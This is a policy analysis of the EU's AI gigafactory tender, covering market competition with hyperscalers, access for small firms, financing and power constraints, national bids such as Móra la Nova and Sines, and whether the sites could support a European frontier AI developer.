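Colocation data centres rent out space, power and cooling to companies that install their own computers. According to the European Commission, their operators often lease new space to AWS, Microsoft and Google because this brings a quicker return on investment. The Commission expects the three companies to account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. That figure covers demand in general, not just leases in new buildings.

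According to the assessment, the largest companies can use their position as "anchor tenants" to influence where operators build and secure the best sites, while European cloud providers get the remaining space on worse terms. Vacancy in Europe's main data centre markets has fallen to 7.4%, and asking prices for small leases of 100 kilowatts have risen by 51% since 2022.

In June 2026 the Commission identified large advance leases by hyperscalers as part of Europe's problem. Eight weeks later EuroHPC, on whose board the Commission sits, opened a tender that allows such leases. A gigafactory differs from other data centres in that it sells computing time and services as well as space, has public customers from the start, and needs a plan to attract others. But for its lenders, as for those of any data centre, one well-known company that rents 20,000 chips for five years is a safer source of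 income than hundreds of start-ups that may go bankrupt or change provider.

### Who gains from chips, cloud services and models

Chip makers gain no matter who rents the computers. Nvidia is likely to benefit most, since it makes most of the accelerators on EuroHPC's list. The orders would be modest by industry standards, though. The seven consortia need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment to receive the full EU contribution in phase 1, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The gigafactories would do little to increase or reduce Nvidia's market power. Each consortium buys its own equipment, so Europe does not get the bargaining power of a single large order.

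EuroHPC JU gives points for a supply strategy that deals with lock-in, exclusive supply and bundling, where a seller makes customers buy several products together. This could encourage a consortium to keep AMD or Google as an alternative. But these issues are only part of the supply chain score, which makes up 1.6% of the final score.

In cloud services, the plan could create larger European competitors. The French provider OVHcloud invested €361 million in its 2025 financial year, according to the European Commission, and a gigafactory costs more than ten times as much, so few European cloud companies could build one alone. Early government contracts gave American providers steady revenue and helped them expand their services, according to the Commission's assessment. AWS, for example, won a $600 million contract from the Central Intelligence Agency in 2013. A large gigafactory would receive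 a comparable amount, up to €400 million, from public buyers in phase 1.

The example is less encouraging in another respect. AWS sold the government its own cloud services and could then offer what it had learned to other customers, but a gigafactory operator that rented most of its chips to a hyperscaler would mainly learn how to lease out hardware. The Commission's assessment describes a similar outcome among European telecoms companies, most of which entered the cloud business by partnering with American providers and became "de facto resellers" of their services.

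Public contracts can also strengthen established companies. The winners get five years of guaranteed revenue, and EuroHPC's rules allow large telecoms companies or American investors to be among them. A European neocloud that loses or doesn't enter the competition will face a rival with a more secure income. The tender could therefore increase European providers' combined market share while reducing their number.

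The plan's effect on competition among AI model developers depends partly on what each site offers. EuroHPC does not require any of the models in a site's ready-made services to be European. If public administrations mostly choose a leading American model, some of the money for European computing could go to its developer. A wide choice of open models would help small companies compete in adapting them. Cheaper computing could also help new European developers, though they need much more than that to succeed.

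Chip makers are the most certain to gain from the plan, and European cloud companies are the least certain. The plan will make the market for AI computing somewhat more competitive if European operators sell most of their capacity directly to many customers. If they instead lease it in large blocks to hyperscalers, the plan will expand the incumbents' capacity while others finance the construction.

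### Access for small firms and researchers

Small firms and researchers are guaranteed access only to the computing time that the EU buys and provides for free, which they share with public bodies.

At €2 an hour each, the €1 billion of EU money for phase 1 would pay for about 11,400 H100-equivalents running continuously for five years, or 5% of the seven sites' minimum capacity. Roughly 44% of that time is for ready-made services. The remaining 6,400 H100-equivalents could support about 100 projects at any one time if each used 64 of them. This would be valuable to a start-up or a university group, but the programme is small compared with the cloud market. The matching national purchases would double the public time, though the rule on free access applies to the EU's half.

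EuroHPC JU requires bidders to explain how small firms will be able to develop and test AI at the site, and evaluators consider the benefits to start-ups and science. But the tender specifications do not reserve a fixed number of hours for small firms or researchers, so both may have to compete with public bodies for the same computing time.

Free access could still weaken one of the hyperscalers' advantages. Cloud companies give start-ups credits, hoping they will build their products on the company's platform and stay. The European Commission cites findings by the British regulator Ofcom that AWS offers up to $100,000, Microsoft up to $150,000 and Google up to $200,000 over two years. A start-up that developed its model at a gigafactory with open tools would be freer to choose a provider later. But it would then have to pay to run its product, and might choose AWS for its wider range of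 services. AWS and Microsoft each offer more than 200 services, compared with about 80 at OVHcloud.

### Conditions on the remaining capacity

Small firms that need more than the free computing time will have to pay the operator's commercial price, which EuroHPC does not limit. Its experts check whether a consortium's prices are likely to make the business profitable, but not whether small customers can afford them. The specifications also do not require the operator to offer all customers the same terms or to reserve commercial capacity for European users.

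| Condition in the tender or general law | Time the public buys | Time sold to other customers | Capacity an anchor customer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Fixed in the bid, with later adjustments | No limit | No limit |
| Screening of users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data kept in the EU | Yes | Yes, in the operator's core environment | Only the site's own operating data |
| Open or European software | Affects the score | Affects the score | No condition |
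| Right to switch provider | EU Data Act | EU Data Act | EU Data Act |

Even the public price depends partly on the large cloud companies. To adjust it for phase 2, EuroHPC JU will track published rental prices from up to eight providers, including AWS, Microsoft and Google. If the market leaders cut their prices, public buyers will pay less, but if they keep prices high, public buyers will benefit less from cheaper hardware.

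The points for open or European software cover only the gigafactory's own systems, including how well they work with the EuroHPC Federation Platform, which is meant to link EuroHPC's computers. A hyperscaler can use its own closed software in its section.

The Data Act, a general EU law, fills part of the gap. It gives cloud customers a right to switch provider and covers interoperability, and it should apply to cloud services in a gigafactory too. It makes it easier for customers to leave a provider, but does not guarantee them access to a gigafactory or a low price.

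### Competition law and ownership rules

Public purchasing can add capacity to the market, but it affects only the sites that win contracts. Competition rules can change how the largest companies treat customers across the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) does this by imposing special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their users.

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Microsoft Azure the first gatekeepers for cloud computing, according to its announcement, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Neither had met the Act's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission instead considered their market position. It called them "important gateways"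 for businesses and noted that they had led the market for nearly two decades, The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports. It also found that their proprietary features make it hard to switch providers, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

AWS and Microsoft have six months to comply. They must make it easier to move data and let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). These duties should also cover services that either company sells from a gigafactory. The decisions do not apply to Google Cloud. The DMA does not cover chips, so the Commission would need ordinary competition law to act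 against Nvidia. It is still investigating whether the DMA suits cloud services.

Ownership rules instead decide who may sell to certain customers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would favour providers under EU ownership and control for the most sensitive uses, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. This could move a large part of public spending to European companies. The gigafactory tender, by contrast, applies its ownership test only to the coordinator. CCIA, an industry group backed by hyperscalers, calls the proposed act discriminatory and unworkable. The act could also protect weak European providers from competition and raise costs for public bodies.

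Neither approach would build a gigafactory. A customer who can easily leave AWS still needs another provider to move to, so new capacity and stricter competition rules could reinforce each other. EuroHPC could also use its own contracts to limit concentration. About 63% of the planned capacity and 80% of the possible EU money belong to phase 2, which depends on each consortium meeting its contractual objectives. If those objectives included a maximum share for any single customer, EuroHPC could refuse to pay for the expansion of a site that exceeded it. Such a limit would increase the risk that the operator could not fill the site.

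## Whether seven gigafactories can be financed, powered and filled

A winning consortium has to raise the full construction cost, open within 18 months and find customers for all the computing time that governments do not buy. In 2025 dozens of groups said they wanted to try. By November 2026 a few bids were concrete, and at least two of those had not been ready by the tender's original deadline.

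### From expressions of interest to bids

The 76 respondents of June 2025 included data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers and financial investors, according to BeBeez. They risked very little by responding, because an expression of interest was not binding, and EuroHPC was still considering upfront grants that year. A bid in the tender requires money from the host government, detailed plans for the first phase and binding hourly prices. Most of the 76 were always likely to drop out or merge, but far fewer bidders can fill the seven places.

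The number of governments willing to pay is a better measure of serious interest. The 2025 proposals covered 16 member states, and Verdict reports that 18 countries, including Sweden, later signed the joint purchasing agreement. Agence Europe lists only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as participants in Lot 2, which covers the large sites and has three places. If two of these countries failed to produce an acceptable bid, little competition would remain.

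Economía Digital reported on 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, that no bids had arrived. The deadline for medium sites was later extended because, according to EuroHPC JU, governments needed time for their budgets. Companies also needed more time. In late September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. The sale of its land was approved only in mid-November, and a Nordic-Baltic consortium introduced itself on 16 November, four days after the original deadline. The lack of bids in October therefore points to slow preparation more than to a lack of interest.

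The deadline for large sites passed on 3 December. No public list of bidders appeared in the first days afterwards, so the number of serious competitors for Lot 2 remains uncertain.

### The Spanish and Portuguese plans

Spain wants to build a gigafactory at Móra la Nova, a town of about 3,300 people on the river Ebro in Catalonia, with a second site at San Fernando de Henares, near Madrid. The partners are the state technology investment company SETT, the telecoms group Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. Plans for Móra la Nova have included 54 MW at first and up to 179 MW later.

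According to Castaño's *Ramon López de Mántaras, expert en IA* (2026), the budget is €5 billion of public and private money, and the first phase could open in 2028. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said in August that he was "absolutely convinced" Spain would host one of the first gigafactories (Europa Press, *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías*, 2026).

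Portugal's site is Sines, a deep-water port where submarine data cables come ashore. The state-owned development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering the project. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the government approved up to €200 million in June 2026 for computing time in the first stage and expects EuroHPC to match it. The article values the wider project at around €4 billion.

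The Portugal Brief also describes Sines as part of an Iberian bid shared with Spain. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) limit the EU to buying €200 million of computing time from each large project in the first phase, however many countries take part. If Sines and a Spanish site were both planned as full-size gigafactories in a joint bid, each would receive €100 million, half of what Portugal expects. A project that spans several countries is also allowed only one eligible site in each, so Spain would have to choose between Móra la Nova and San Fernando de Henares. Separate bids would avoid both problems, but Spain and Portugal would then compete with each other for the three places.

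### The Nordic-Baltic and French plans

AI Gigafactory Northern would spread one gigafactory over several countries. Its partners are Nokia, the Swedish telecoms company Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have named Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia as sites but have not yet chosen one in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would provide software platforms for training and running models.

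None of the four countries is on the list for Lot 2, so the consortium will probably bid for a medium site. It has until 4 February to do so. Each host country must submit its own commitment letter, so the bid depends on up to four national budgets.

The scoring also gives the consortium a reason to concentrate its chips. At least one site must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, and EuroHPC JU counts only sites of that size when it awards points for scale. If Oulu had 75,000 and the other three sites had 10,000 each, the bid would be scored on 75,000 rather than the total of 105,000. Putting 100,000 in Oulu alone would earn 5 more points in the final score. Evaluators can make up some of the difference by giving credit for projects that serve several national AI communities.

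France has offered to host a gigafactory and pledged €100 million, exactly the national share for a medium site, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The best-known French project, AION, is much larger than a medium site needs to be. Led by Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, it has planned for 200 MW and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s. In Lot 1, the EU would spend at most €500 million on the site over both phases. Bids earn no extra points for scale above 100,000 H100-equivalents, so demand from private customers would have to justify any capacity beyond that.

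| Plan | Sites | Power | Public purchases, phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Móra la Nova and San Fernando de Henares | 54 MW, later up to 179 MW, at Móra la Nova | Up to €200 million from the EU, with national matching |
| Portugal | Sines | At least 150 MW required in phase 2 | Up to €200 million pledged, with EU matching |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | Oulu, Iru, Valmiera and a site in Sweden | At least 120 MW required in phase 2 | Up to €100 million from the EU, with national matching |
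| AION | France | 200 MW planned | €100 million pledged, with EU matching |

The figures for Portugal assume a separate bid, and the power figures for Portugal and the Nordic-Baltic plan are the tender's normal minimums.

Portugal has pledged twice as much as France, although its economy is about a tenth the size, so its pledge is about 20 times as large relative to its economy. If both countries won a place, they would together provide €300 million of the €1 billion in national money that the seven sites need for phase 1.

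Several groups in Germany, including Deutsche Telekom and the Blue Swan project near Schweinfurt in Bavaria, have prepared competing plans. If the German budget covers only one site, only the highest-scoring German bid can win.

### Raising the money

For a large gigafactory, the firm public contract is worth €400 million over five years, which is only 8% of the Spanish project's €5 billion budget and 10% of the Portuguese project's €4 billion. Lenders will want to know who provides the rest of the income.

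EuroHPC JU will have independent financial institutions check whether each project can attract loans. Bidders can earn up to 25 points for the investment they have secured and their plan to raise the rest. They need at least 15 of those points to stay in the competition. They may count on support from the European Investment Bank and from the "InvestAI Facility", although the EU has not set up the €20 billion fund it announced under that name.

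The EU budget has not been approved, but a consortium's projections for phase 2 must assume that the EU will spend the full €400 million at a medium site or €800 million at a large one, and that governments will match it. Four-fifths of the public income in these projections is therefore money that nobody has committed, and a cautious lender would leave it out.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how many customers a site needs. Suppose a large gigafactory costs €5 billion, the upper end of EuroHPC's rough minimum for developing and operating one, and investors want their money back over five years with a 10% annual return. One euro a year for five years is worth €3.79 today at that rate, so the site must earn:

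€5 billion ÷ 3.79 = €1.32 billion a year

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it has 876 million hours a year to sell. The share it must sell depends on the average price.

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Share of hours to sell, €4 billion site | Share of hours to sell, €5 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| €1.50 | 80% | 100% |
| €2.00 | 60% | 75% |
| €2.50 | 48% | 60% |

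At a rental price of €2, the €5 billion site breaks even if it sells three-quarters of its time. At €1.50 it has to sell all of it, which no operator can do in practice because machines need maintenance and customers come and go. A fall in rental prices is therefore as dangerous as a shortage of customers, and prices tend to fall when a new generation of chips does the same work more cheaply.

The calculation is strict in spreading the whole cost over five years, since buildings and power connections last much longer. If investors spread it over eight, the site would need to sell only 53% of its time at €2, but it would have to earn the same price for chips in their eighth year as in their first. Operators would more likely replace the chips before then, at considerable expense.

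### Finding the customers

Public buyers can fill only part of a site. Even if the entire €5 billion counted as computing equipment, the 17% caps would limit EU and national purchases to €1.7 billion over both phases. At €2 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would buy 19% of the capacity for five years. Other customers would have to rent about 56% of the capacity, or 56,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock.

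A single frontier developer could take all the capacity that a gigafactory's operator needs to rent out. A company that trains or runs a specialised model might need only 64 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about €1.1 million a year. The operator would need 875 such companies at the same time to fill the same capacity, and seven sites with the same occupancy would need more than 5,000.

The think tanks that doubt there are enough customers rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as Europe's shortage of frontier developers and the low share of enterprises that use AI. This evidence makes it unlikely that a few large European customers will fill the sites. It is weaker evidence of how much computing time thousands of smaller customers would buy, because that depends heavily on price and on what the operator offers.

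Supporters reply that companies cannot buy time on machines that have not been built. Markus Kemper, president of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, says Europe has an absolute shortage of AI processing capacity, according to The Portugal Brief. His chamber has an interest in attracting investment to Portugal, but low vacancy and rising rents in Europe's data centres also suggest that space is scarce. But much of the demand for that space comes from the large American cloud companies.

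Demand has also grown since the first studies. The share of enterprises using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat. Most of these enterprises use finished products, such as chatbots and office software, and do not need to rent chips. The companies that supply these products choose where to run them, and many have their own data centres. More AI use will bring customers to a gigafactory mainly if European software companies run their services there, or if businesses run open models on rented chips.

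Inference suits the current plan better than frontier training does. An operator can divide it among sites in several countries, as AI Gigafactory Northern intends, and customers need it every day, while a training run ends after a few weeks or months. But customers have many other providers, and one who runs a model on 64 chips can leave much more easily than a developer who has moved an entire training project.

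Use of the AI factories is only a limited guide to the gigafactories' sales. Start-ups and small firms get support there for free, so even full bookings would not show how many users would pay €2 an hour. Advance contracts would be much better evidence. Letters of intent count in the evaluation, but customers can usually withdraw from them without paying.

Opening in two phases reduces the danger. If costs scaled with size, a large site that opened with 40,000 H100-equivalents would need about 400 paying customers of the same kind, less than half the number the full site would need. The operator could see how quickly customers signed up before buying the remaining chips. It would still have to pay early for land, buildings and power connections large enough for the second phase.

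### Power and construction

Phase 1 needs fairly little electricity. EuroHPC JU gives an indicative range of 15–30 MW for a medium site and 20–50 MW for a large one, which many existing data centres exceed. In phase 2, the minimum is normally 120 MW for a medium site and 150 MW for a large one.

Consortia have 12 months to complete the expansion once the EU money is available. A new high-voltage connection can take several years in a crowded part of the European grid, so bidders need to secure the full capacity long before they know whether the EU will pay for phase 2. Evaluators give up to 8 points for the grid connection and backup supplies, and up to 8 for land and permits. A bid needs at least 5 points on each.

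Seven gigafactories would add only modestly to the EU's electricity demand. Four medium sites and three large ones would need a combined 930 MW. If they ran continuously, they would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.3% of the EU's electricity consumption. The difficulty is finding 120 MW for a medium site, or 150 MW for a large one, in one place by a certain date.

The date of the grid connection matters more to the operator than the price of electricity. At €100 per megawatt-hour, a site that used 50 MW all year would pay about €44 million, and halving the price would save €22 million. If the €1.18 billion of computing equipment in a large site's first phase is useful for five years, leaving it idle for a year because the connection is late wastes about €235 million. The cheap electricity in Sweden and Finland helps, but a site with a confirmed connection and permits could be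 a better investment than one with cheaper power and a long wait.

In Portugal, Kemper's main concern is bureaucracy. Sines has land, cables and energy infrastructure, but slow permits could use up much of the 18 months allowed for construction. Móra la Nova has made more visible progress. In November the authorities approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres in the Molló industrial estate, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Castaño's *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Catalan government had also given its final planning approval. Both decisions came just in time for the December deadline but would have missed the original one.

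The price of chips is a bigger obstacle than the number needed. Together, all seven sites could meet their first minimums with about 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, or roughly 420 racks. But a consortium quotes a binding price to public buyers before it orders most of its equipment. If a shortage of chips or memory raised the equipment cost of a large site by 10%, the consortium would pay at least €118 million more, while the EU's contribution would stay at €200 million. The consortium could try to charge commercial customers more if competitors faced the same increase.

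EuroHPC JU asks bidders how they would handle volatile prices and late deliveries. A consortium could protect itself against both by ordering early, but it would then own expensive chips before its building or power supply was ready.

### The dispute at Móra la Nova

Móra la Nova is in Ribera d'Ebre, a district that depends heavily on nuclear power. Tena reports in *Mora la Nova i el tren de la IA* that the nearby Ascó nuclear plant is due to begin closing in about four years, and that local officials want the gigafactory to replace it in the local economy. The Spanish and Catalan governments present the project as a boost for the area and a strategic investment in European technology.

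Opponents have formed a platform called Aturem la gigafactoria d'IA ("Let's stop the AI gigafactory"), which includes the environmental groups GEPEC and Ecologistes en Acció, the trade union CGT and several local associations. They object to the project's use of water and electricity, doubt the promised jobs and accuse its promoters of secrecy (Alexandre, 2026, *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*).

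Alexandre's headline equates the site's electricity use with that of 180,000 homes, which is plausible. If a household uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, that is 72 MW of continuous demand, between the site's planned initial and final capacities. At 150 MW, the tender's normal minimum for a large site, it would use as much electricity as about 375,000 homes. The promoters can point out that a region with a large nuclear plant already has strong power lines. Those lines may have room after the plant closes, but the region will also have lost a major source of low-carbon electricity.

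The AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras, who founded the Spanish National Research Council's AI institute, questions whether such centres make sense at a time of worsening heat and drought. He compares a gigafactory to a petrochemical plant rather than a car factory, Castaño reports. Its water use would depend largely on the cooling system. Closed systems that recirculate water consume much less than those that cool by evaporation, but they often use more electricity. Committing to a particular system and an annual limit on water use would answer this objection much better than general promises of regional growth.

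The tender gives bidders some reason to make such commitments. Sustainability is worth up to 10 points in the technical evaluation, and a bid must earn at least 5. But these points cover low-carbon energy, emissions and water together, and make up only 2% of the final score.

The complaint about secrecy is harder for the promoters to dismiss. The Catalan government is a partner in the bid and also approved the planning for the site. There may be good reasons for both roles, since a public partner can speed up a project and defend local interests. But residents have to trust the same government to promote the gigafactory and to judge its effects. Publishing the expected water use, the grid agreement and the number of permanent jobs would let residents check the promoters' promises.

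## Whether the plan could produce a frontier AI developer

If the gigafactories open, a European company or research institute could rent enough chips in one place to train a very large model. A large site, once finished, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Most of the Claude models that the American developer Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing than that. The run might cost around €140 million, which is a lot for a start-up, but frontier developers spend many times as much on experiments, serving users and preparing the next model.

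### The price of one training run

Meta achieved between 38% and 43% of its H100s' peak speed when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, so 40% is a realistic assumption. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or 69.4 million hours on a single H100

The next table divides these hours among the chips at a large gigafactory, at its two minimum sizes of 40,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figures are for a run that uses the whole site, at an assumed cost of €2 per hour for each H100-equivalent.

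| Training compute | H100-hours | Time on 40,000 | Time on 100,000 | Cost at €2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 7 days | 3 days | €14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 72 days | 29 days | €139 million |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 208 million | 217 days | 87 days | €417 million |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.04 billion | 3 years | 434 days | €2.1 billion |

Real training runs take somewhat longer because they are interrupted. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and each time the engineers had to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

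The times also depend on which chips the operator buys. A site could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 13,800 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, but each does only about four times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. A run using only 16-bit numbers would therefore take 52 days. It would take 12 days if developers could use only 8-bit numbers and still achieve 40% of the chips' peak speed. Most large runs mix the two formats, so 29 days is a reasonable middle estimate.

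The price is the least certain part of the calculation because no gigafactory exists yet. Judging by recent hardware costs, it could fall below €2. The French AI developer Mistral borrowed €722 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, as Laurent reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (2026). If these are GB300s, they count as about 62,800 H100-equivalents under the tender's scoring. Spread over five years of continuous use, the loan comes to €0.26 per H100-equivalent hour, before interest, electricity, buildings, staff and idle time. At a rental price of €1, a 10^26 run would cost €69 million, but a €5 billion site could not recover its cost in five years at that price.

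At €2 an hour, €400 million of public money would buy 200 million hours of computing time at a large site in its first phase, enough for 2.9 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. But the public buyers will take 40% of that time as ready-made AI services, which leaves 120 million hours for developing models, or 1.7 runs. The price of those hours also includes a managed development environment, which costs more than bare chips. If the price is above €2, the money will cover fewer than 1.7 runs.

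### How much computing recent frontier models took

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

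The total includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

These figures weaken the argument in Regulation 2026/150 that the next frontier models will need far more chips than the best AI factories have. A developer with sole use of the German supercomputer JUPITER could complete a 10^26 run in about four months. The machine's scientific users would never give it up for that long, so Europe would gain something from a larger site. But the lack of enough chips in one place cannot be the main reason no European developer has produced a model of this class.

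The statement covers "most" Claude models, and the exceptions are probably the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates training compute from public data, told backslashN in a reply that he considered the statement consistent with higher figures for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had just halved an earlier one in response to the announcement. If they are roughly right, a newly opened large gigafactory would need seven months to train a model like Fable 5.0 and three years to train its successor.

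A European developer would probably also need more computing than Anthropic to get the same result. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A newcomer would have to rediscover many of these methods, copy the ones that become public or hire people who know them. If its methods were a third as efficient, a model that took Anthropic 10^26 FLOP to train would take the newcomer 3 × 10^26. At €2 an hour, that would cost €417 million, more than the entire public purchase at a large site in the first phase.

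Once better algorithms spread, they also help developers behind the frontier. A small team can now train a model that only the largest companies could have afforded a few years ago. Small teams may be able to train the equivalent of today's frontier models by the time the first gigafactories open, between mid-2028 and mid-2029, but the frontier will also have advanced by then. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Computing remains an important input in his view, but it is also the one a developer can most easily buy.

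### Gigafactories and the largest clusters elsewhere

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Like the tender, it measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, but it bases them on peak 8-bit operations alone, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. On Epoch's measure, a large gigafactory with 13,800 Vera Rubin chips would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

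| Site | H100-equivalents, Epoch's measure | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, United States | No comparable current figure | 1,037 MW |
| SpaceX Colossus 2, United States | About 1.2 million | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, United States | No comparable current figure | 824 MW |
| Large gigafactory at its final minimum size | About 120,000 with Vera Rubin chips | 150 MW normally required |
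| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The power figures for the American sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. About four-fifths of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The capacity of Colossus 2 is derived from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site by computing capacity.

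If a single job could use all of Colossus 2, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in two and a half days. No developer needs to train that fast, but the extra capacity lets researchers run many large experiments side by side, train a bigger model when it seems worthwhile and still have chips left to serve customers. A team that rented an entire gigafactory could attempt one large run a month, and each failure would set it back another month.

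The comparison will probably be worse for Europe by the time its sites open. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Under the tender, a large gigafactory must reach the same number, measured on the tender's own scale, by the end of its second phase, which is unlikely to be complete before 2029. The largest data centre now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW in 2028, fifteen times the minimum for a large gigafactory.

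Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much closer in size to the European plans. Huawei has spent an estimated $6.4 billion on it so far, slightly more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to cost. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers cleared the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. The site reached 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and Epoch expects about 141,000 by early 2028. A large gigafactory must open within 18 months of signing its contract, with a capacity that Huawei took 31 months to reach. However, European operators can buy much faster chips and may start from an existing building.

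The European sites would thus be a respectable size by Chinese standards but small by American ones. Whether that is enough to produce a frontier developer depends on how the owner uses the computers, since frontier developers use only some of their computing for a model's final training.

### What a developer pays for besides the final run

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $109 million a day. A 10^26 FLOP training run costing €139 million (roughly $160 million) would equal a day and a half of this spending. In the first phase, the EU and national governments would spend €2 billion over five years across all seven gigafactories, which would cover three weeks of Anthropic's spending.

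Much of the rest goes on experiments. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings, and most of these models are never released. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, newspapers marvelled that it had cost less than $6 million to train. DeepSeek explained in its technical report that this figure covered only the 2.8 million GPU-hours of the final run and excluded earlier research and trials. A developer that bought only those GPU-hours would have needed the completed design to produce the same model.

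Successful models need more computing still, because people use them. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token, a word or part of a word, that it reads or writes. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. If ten million people each processed 100,000 tokens a day with such a model, which is easy to do with an AI agent that reads documents or code, the daily total would be:

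2 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

After 111 days the service would have performed 10^26 operations, as many as a training run. Chips are usually less efficient at serving a model than at training one, so the service would occupy more of them. Unlike training, serving brings in revenue from the start, which pays for the next model. A developer with a good model but no customers would have to ask its investors or a government for another €140 million each time it trained a new one.

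The distinction between serving users and doing research is also disappearing. Anthropic now tracks how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how it allocates its computing, and it published both measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A company whose models write code and run experiments needs chips for those models as well as for its customers. It also has an advantage in research if its model is better than its competitors' models. A European newcomer could rent access to a strong American model, but its competitor would set the terms.

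Staff and data are harder to obtain than computing power, which a developer can rent. It needs people to choose experiments, diagnose failing training runs and collect or create the problems on which the model practises during reinforcement learning. Few people have done this at the largest scale, and most of them already work for companies that can offer more money and more chips. The gigafactories would make Europe more attractive to them because good researchers want computing power. But the tender pays operators to run data centres and leaves others to hire research teams. The "CERN for AI" proposals would instead put researchers, computers and decisions about what to train in one organisation.

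Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing of five frontier developers, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Google DeepMind is based in London, which shows that Europe can produce and keep first-rate researchers, but the company depends on Google's computers and revenue.

### Mistral

Mistral is the obvious European candidate. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. Samsung led the round, and Mistral will use part of the money for more computing to train its models.

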